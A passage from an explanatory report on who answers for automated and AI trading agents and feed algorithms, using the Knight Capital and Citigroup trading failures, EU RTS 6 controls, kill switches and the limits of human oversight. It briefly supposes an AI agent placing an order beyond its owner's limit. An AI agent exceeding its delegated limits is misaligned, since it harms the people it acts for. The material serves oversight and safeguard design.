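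Michael Selig, the chairman of the CFTC, raised this problem at a forum on 28 October 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reported his example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether, locking up the cryptocurrency to earn rewards, which it spends on groceries. Selig asked whether the developer of such software would have to register with regulators, who was responsible for what it did, and how a regulator could find the customer behind its trades. He pointed out that current rules are based on the assumption that regulators can identify each market participant and its role. The refrigerator's owner and manufacturer might not think of themselves as a trader and a financial firm.

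The CFTC still seemed to be deciding what to do. In May, Corso (2026) reported in *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* that the agency might propose rules on how exchanges and other regulated firms use AI. In October, Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. Customers who lose money in the meantime have to rely on their contracts and older law.

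Under older law, a client can hold a human agent, such as an estate agent, responsible for exceeding instructions. But a program has no money and can't be sued, so a court has to decide which of the people and firms around it to hold responsible. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a purely financial loss like the $450.

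Purchases are somewhat better protected. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says that American consumers currently rely on credit card regulations when an agent makes a fraudulent purchase. Those rules are easiest to apply when a stranger uses a stolen card. If an agent that the cardholder connected buys the wrong thing, the case is harder because the bank may reply that the cardholder authorised it.

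In June, Breeden listed the open questions about such payments: how a user can securely consent to many transactions at once, how to settle disputes, and who pays for mistaken or fraudulent transactions. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should change. Breeden doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. Frequent approval requests can also defeat their purpose, since a customer who has already approved fifty that day is unlikely to read the next one.

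### Knowing whose agent it is

Banks must already check who their customers are, and proposals to do the same for agents are often called "know your agent". A useful check would have to establish more than identity. In the example, a regulator who traced the order to the customer's account would know who had lost money, but not whether the agent had permission to buy the token.

A customer can show that a trading agent exceeded its instructions with a record of delegation, which links the customer, the agent and its version, the limits the customer set and the order the agent sent. If the record shows a $100 limit and a $900 order, the breach is obvious. If the broker received the limit in a form its software could read, it could have blocked the order, so there is a strong case for making it pay. If the broker never received the limit, the customer has a better claim against the developer,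 because its product misread a clear instruction. The customer's claim is weakest if he asked the agent only to "invest sensibly".

Standards bodies are working on such records. An official at NIST, the American standards agency, said it was looking for basic requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who had delegated a task to them. NIST received about 650 responses to a paper on the subject. It has also found people giving agents their own login details. When an agent logs in as its owner, the record looks as if the owner had acted, so the owner lacks the evidence he would need in a dispute.

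Identifying agents also has a drawback for the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that several groups discussed the problem of identifying agents at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and asks what identification means for the people the agents act for. If every shop and broker could see the same permanent agent number, they could combine their records of a person's purchases and trades. One way to avoid this would be to give each broker a different number for the agent and let only a regulator or court link the numbers.

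A technical standard can't decide who pays or force a firm to keep the records. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a likely division of labour in which standards bodies write the technical requirements, governments impose duties and independent evaluators check compliance. Who would have the power to enforce the rules remains unsettled. In the article's example of what happens without good identification, the American government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everybody out for 18 days. A broker that couldn't tell one customer's faulty agent from the rest might also have to shut them all out.

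### When each person loses very little

Many people with a good claim will never file it because the likely recovery isn't worth their time. Suppose a fault in a broker's program costs 400,000 customers $3 each, or $1.2 million in total. If a complaint takes $50 worth of time and succeeds 60% of the time, a customer who complains would recover $1.80 on average. A group action with the same chance of success would recover $720,000 on average, so it would be worth bringing even if it cost $300,000. But each customer would receive less than $3 after costs, and the lawyers might earn far more than any customer.

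EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue for compensation or an order to stop the practice, including over breaches of the Digital Services Act, the GDPR and the main rules on investment services. In the United States, brokers' contracts usually send individual disputes to arbitration, but FINRA's rules still let customers join a class action in court. Group actions work best when a firm's records show how much each customer lost. They are much harder to bring over a content feed, since the same ranking may have kept one user awake and helped another find a doctor.

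Group actions also require somebody to notice the harm, and a customer who gets a slightly worse price on each trade has no reason to suspect it. In 2017 Citadel Securities, a large American dealer, agreed to pay $22.6 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled brokers about how it priced their customers' orders. According to the SEC, two of its algorithms neither gave customers the best price the firm could see nor tried to get it. A customer would have needed the dealer's market data to discover this.

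A regulator can find such a pattern in order records and act for people who don't know they lost anything. But it may be slow, as in the Citadel case, where the trades dated from 2007 to 2010. A penalty also compensates nobody unless the regulator passes the money on. In 2021, FINRA ordered Robinhood to pay thousands of customers about $12.6 million plus interest, in addition to a $57 million fine, over failures that included system outages and misleading information.

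For small losses spread over many people, regulators should therefore take the lead, with group actions as a check on regulators that don't act. Individual complaints are still the best way to reverse one demotion or cancel one absurd trade, because the person affected knows the facts and needs a quick answer. Complaints can also point to a wider fault. If hundreds of health workers win appeals over the same rule, the platform has good reason to run its classifier again on similar videos whose creators never complained.

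## Limits, shutdown and repair

A successful complaint corrects one result after the harm is done. Firms and exchanges use several safeguards to limit the damage while a program is still running. They are listed here in the order they take effect.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Who or what acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade control | An order breaks a limit on price, size or frequency | Software at the firm, before the order leaves | The limit is too high, ignores the total of many orders, or lets a trader click past it |
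| Live monitoring | An alert, or an odd price or position | The trader and a separate risk team | Alerts arrive in hundreds, or nobody has the job of reading them |
| Kill switch | Losses pass a limit, or someone decides that a program is out of control | Software outside the program, or staff | Staff look for the cause first, and trades already made still stand |
| Circuit breaker | A large price move | The exchange | It acts only after prices have moved, and misses errors that move them less |
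| Later repair | An investigation or a complaint | Engineers, sometimes on a regulator's orders | They fix only the exact fault that occurred |

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

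Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. It reused the marker that had once switched on Power Peg to identify the program's orders.

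From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which sent order after order without recording that the customer already had all the shares. Another part of Knight's system did record this, but it didn't pass it to the router.

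In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10.2 million for every minute the fault lasted. (This is an average, since the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the positions.)

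Knight had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit. At the average pace, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit almost immediately. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

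Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Reverting to an older version is normally a sensible response to a bad update, but it is safe only if the inputs also suit that version.

Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but this control didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. The SEC pointed to the simpler check of comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. This could have stopped the router whatever the cause of the fault.

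Knight had assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the SEC's rule on market access. Staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, one of Knight's trading desks sent out prices based on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) described as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

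### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading arm had many more working controls, which stopped most of a much larger error. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

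The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price. The price feed was down, so the program used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

Citigroup used two kinds of limit at this stage. A hard block stops an order and a trader can't override it, while a soft block only gives a warning. The basket set off 711 warnings, hard and soft, in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. One of these warnings should have shown the value of the whole basket, but because market data was missing, it said the figure was unavailable. A final window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

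| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| In the mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

(The regulator's rounded values don't add up exactly.) Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled everything, about 14 minutes after trading began. That was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

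The firm probably avoided a much larger loss because of the algorithm the trader had picked. Like the pension fund's, it aimed for the day's volume-weighted average price, so it spread the orders over the whole day. If it had sold at once, the 42 orders that no control had stopped could have reached the market in seconds.

The FCA found that one more hard block, on the value of a whole basket, would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had not introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020 because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and it didn't review the change for two years.

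Live monitoring also failed. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave for a bank holiday in Britain, and the desk covering for it took no action on 284 alerts about very large orders. The covering staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). That team sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

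The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total. Within two weeks of the error, the firm had added a basket limit of $4 billion in London and cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. These limits would stop another $444 billion basket, but the basket limit wouldn't block a $58 million basket mistyped as $580 million, so Citigroup still depends on people reading warnings to catch mistakes of that size.

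The wider repair took much longer. From 2018 onwards, the PRA repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor, and in 2024 the firm expected to finish the remaining work by the end of 2025.

### What the EU's rules require

RTS 6 is the EU's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It requires hard limits on each order's price, value and number of shares, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often a strategy may repeat automatically. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published on 26 February as non-binding guidance, explains how national regulators should apply these rules. It draws on a 2024 review of firms' controls, which followed the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, where part of Citigroup's basket had traded.

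Under the briefing, a limit that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block. Traders also mustn't get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to continue, such as re-entering the order's details. If Citigroup had required this, its trader would have had to type the size again and might have noticed the mistake.

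Firms must also apply their limits to both a customer's whole order and the pieces it is split into, and keep a running total of the pieces. The broker's program in the chapter on records sold 20,000 shares instead of 5,000, in orders of 500. Each order would pass a limit of 1,000 shares, but a limit of 5,000 on the running total would stop the program after the tenth order. Knight's router lacked this check on the running total.

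RTS 6 requires firms to test their algorithms before use and after every material change. ESMA lists retraining a model, adding a data feed and changing the kill switch as possible material changes. It also warns that small adjustments can add up. If a program raised its typical order size by 2% a week, its orders would be 2.8 times as large after a year, although no single change looked important. A firm therefore needs to compare a program with the last version it fully tested, not only with last week's.

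Firms must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Knight's router might well have passed this capacity test, since it sent millions of orders without difficulty. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. A test that followed an oversized basket from the trader's screen to the exchange could have revealed the gaps between the systems.

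A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it under RTS 6. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If an AI agent runs on another company's servers, the firm would need a way to block it at the firm's own connection to the exchange.

RTS 6 doesn't mention AI. ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of signals from learned models when they set their limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Explaining this is hard for a complex model, as FMSB's practitioners acknowledge. A limit on orders works even if nobody can explain why they were placed, so it is the more dependable protection.

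Britain has kept a version of RTS 6. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA, the British regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money and judged that all had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm's own servers. But some firms hadn't recorded who was responsible for each control, some compliance staff understood the algorithms poorly, and firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's simulated tests. The FCA required two firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will make improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

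The good result for pre-trade controls deserves some caution. The regulator worked from the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, further data and meetings, and Knight's 2011 assessment had also been favourable. The sample also left out banks such as Citigroup, whose traders enter large orders by hand.

### Whether people can supervise at this speed

Nobody could have approved Knight's 4 million trades one at a time. At five seconds each, the checks would have taken about 5,600 hours, so Knight would have needed about 7,400 people to finish in 45 minutes. Breeden likewise considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve each action an AI agent takes (a "human in the loop").

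People can supervise totals, however. Citigroup's trader discovered the error 11 minutes after entering it, when a risk screen showed a position of −$800 million, falling fast, instead of the roughly +$1.1 billion the trader expected. Two monitoring teams with hundreds of alerts had not found the error by then. Overseers are much more likely to catch an error if they get a few meaningful numbers, each next to its expected value, than if they get every warning.

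Knight averaged about 89,000 trades a minute during the failure. If a supervisor had noticed the problem within one minute and stopped the router in the next, about 178,000 trades would still have gone through. Automatic limits have to cover those first minutes. People are more useful beforehand, when they choose the limits, and afterwards, when they decide whether it is safe to restart.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then make a faulty system look acceptable because a person is formally in charge. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, warned in a 2025 paper on human oversight that common assumptions about it are too optimistic.

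Green wrote about government decisions, where an official may have days to consider a case, but Citigroup's last confirmation window fits his argument well. The window showed the correct total and a person approved it, so the firm's records would include human approval of a $196 billion sale.

Green would have agencies show that people can perform the oversight before the agencies rely on it. A trading firm could do this with drills. On a day when the usual team is away, it could send an oversized basket of orders through a copy of its systems and time how long the staff on duty take to stop it.

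### Stopping one program

A kill switch cancels a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones, but it doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had stopped its router after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million in unwanted positions and lost about $51 million instead of $460 million, assuming both the positions and the losses grew at an even pace.

Knight's staff had no procedure that told them when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the losses grew. A simple comparison suggests how suspicious they needed to be before stopping. Suppose a needless shutdown costs $200,000 in lost business, a runaway program loses $10.2 million a minute, and staff need one more minute to find out which case they are in. If p is the probability that the program is out of control, they should stop it at once if

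p × $10.2 million > (1 − p) × $0.2 million

which is true whenever p is above about 2%. In practice, people may hesitate at much higher probabilities, because the person who causes a needless shutdown gets the blame for it. A firm can reduce this problem by writing down in advance which signs justify a shutdown and by not punishing false alarms.

The switch can be awkward to use. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket, and about three and a half minutes passed between the first suspicion and the cancellation. At the average pace of selling, the firm sold another $350 million of shares in that time.

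Stopping an algorithm can also create risk. A program that buys futures and sells the matching shares is safe only when it has done both, so a shutdown between the two trades leaves the firm exposed to any price move. ESMA expects firms to respond in proportion to the disruption a breach could cause, and they may stop an algorithm in just one market or for one client instead of shutting it down completely.

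The switch that halts an AI agent's trading should work without the model. A model that has misinterpreted the news may also be wrong about whether to stop, and waiting for its response delays the halt. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, the September 2026 preprint, found that none of the papers behind 15 academic designs for trading agents described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the model.

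These gaps are less alarming than they sound because none of the seven code releases could send orders to a market. Anyone who wanted to trade with one would have to write the order-sending code and could add limits there. A broker may also impose its own limits. But people who copy a published design may assume it is complete, so the designers should at least state which protections are missing.

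### Stopping a whole market

An exchange can pause trading even when no firm realises it is at fault. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have their own pauses, linked to price bands. In 2010, a five-second pause in E-mini trading showed that even a very short stop can give buyers time to return.

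These rules are triggered by price moves, so they miss errors that don't move the relevant price far enough. The 4% fall after Citigroup's error would not have reached the American threshold for a market-wide halt. Knight's error might hardly have moved an index, because the firm was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of those stocks, but only a rule for individual stocks could have caught that.

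AI agents at many firms could cause trouble together without any of them breaking a limit, particularly if their models respond to news in similar ways. Breeden said in June that the Project Logos simulation could also be used to explore guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. This is a research plan, and the Bank of England has not proposed such a stop.

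A stop that applied only to AI agents could make a crash worse. Suppose buyers are waiting for 600 shares at $9.90, 400 at $9.50 and 500 at $8.00, and agents placed 500 of the orders for shares at $9.90. Someone who sells 600 shares gets $9.90 for each of them. If a regulator switches off the agents first, the same sale brings in an average of

(100 × 9.90 + 400 × 9.50 + 100 × 8.00) / 600 = $9.32

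The last shares sell for $8.00, and that price might trigger other people's stop-loss orders. Algorithmic firms are already a major source of the orders that others trade against, as the FCA notes, so the danger would grow as they handed more of their trading to agents. Pausing trading for everyone avoids this problem but also stops people from selling when they urgently need cash.

Switching off a faulty model that both trades shares and pays bills could leave customers unable to pay their rent. A regulator could reduce the damage by blocking only new trades, provided it can tell them apart from payments. It would also need a list of the accounts that use the model, which nobody has at present.

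Firms would need something to fall back on. Discussing cyber attacks, Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks planned in 2022. Such a backup would also help with a faulty AI model, but only if it didn't depend on the same model.

### What stopping a feed means

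A trading program can stop sending orders, but a feed always has to put some post first. Stopping a harmful ranking therefore means replacing it with another, and the platform has several to choose from.

The quickest repair is usually to revert a recent change. In the case of the 15-year-old girl whose "not interested" clicks had no effect, the platform could restore the version from before Monday's update. But reverting can fail, as it did at Knight. If the app has since begun to store clicks in a new format, the old model may be unable to read them, in which case her feed won't improve. The platform should first test the old version on a small number of accounts, using current data.

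If no single update is to blame, the platform can change the weights in its scoring formula. In the example of the man facing an operation, the knee video scored 1.10 and his cousin's wedding 1.06, with a weight of −20 on the chance that he would hide a video. With a weight of −30, the scores become

knee surgery: 0.90 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 1.00

wedding: 0.60 + 0.48 − 0.03 = 1.05

and the wedding comes first. The platform can make this change within minutes, because the model's predictions stay the same. But the new weight applies to every user. It also pushes down useful videos that some people dislike, such as the council news, whose score falls from 0.46 to 0.41.

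When the predictions themselves are wrong, the platform has to retrain the model or correct the data it uses about each person. Retraining is slower and may reproduce the fault. The man's history contains many knee videos partly because the platform kept showing them to him, and a new model trained on that history would again predict that he wants more. Engineers could leave out the affected weeks, but they would lose evidence of what he really liked. They could also fill a small share of his feed with randomly chosen posts for a while. His reactions would reveal more about his interests, but his feed would be slightly worse.

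The last option is a feed without profiling, which Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer for each of their recommendation systems. Profiling means using software to assess a person's characteristics, such as interests or behavior, from personal data. A chronological feed or a list of the most popular posts in a country can meet the requirement.

Article 38 lets each user turn off profiling in their feed, but the platform doesn't have to make the unprofiled feed the default, so a user who never looks for the setting gets no benefit. An unprofiled feed can also be harmful. If a misleading video about dieting becomes popular, a feed ranked by popularity will show it to everyone, including people who would never have seen it in a personalized feed.

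### What remains after the repair

Even a perfect repair of the ranking does not undo the old ranking's effects on the user. Suppose the man used to follow 40 accounts that each post once a day. While his feed was full of posts about knees, he also followed ten clinics that each post four times a day. If he now switches to a chronological feed, half of its 80 daily posts will still come from the clinics. Gauthier and colleagues found this kind of persistence among users of X.

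Habits may last as well. Someone who has spent months checking a feed before bed could easily go on doing so after the content improves. The people who post have also adapted. If the old ranking promoted angry posts, the people writing them have built audiences and perhaps incomes that way, and they will probably continue until they see that it no longer works.

A platform can help by showing users which accounts they began to follow during the fault and offering to unfollow them. It shouldn't do this automatically, since the man may be glad to have found one of the clinics. It can also let him erase his viewing history from those weeks, so that the repaired ranking doesn't start from the same predictions.

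To find out whether a repair has worked, the platform could introduce it for a random half of the affected users first and compare the two halves a few weeks later. The other half would keep the fault during that time, which is reasonable if the fault is mild, such as too many knee videos. If the feed is showing extreme dieting videos to a 15-year-old, the platform should repair it for everyone at once and accept weaker evidence, such as a comparison with similar users whom the fault never affected.
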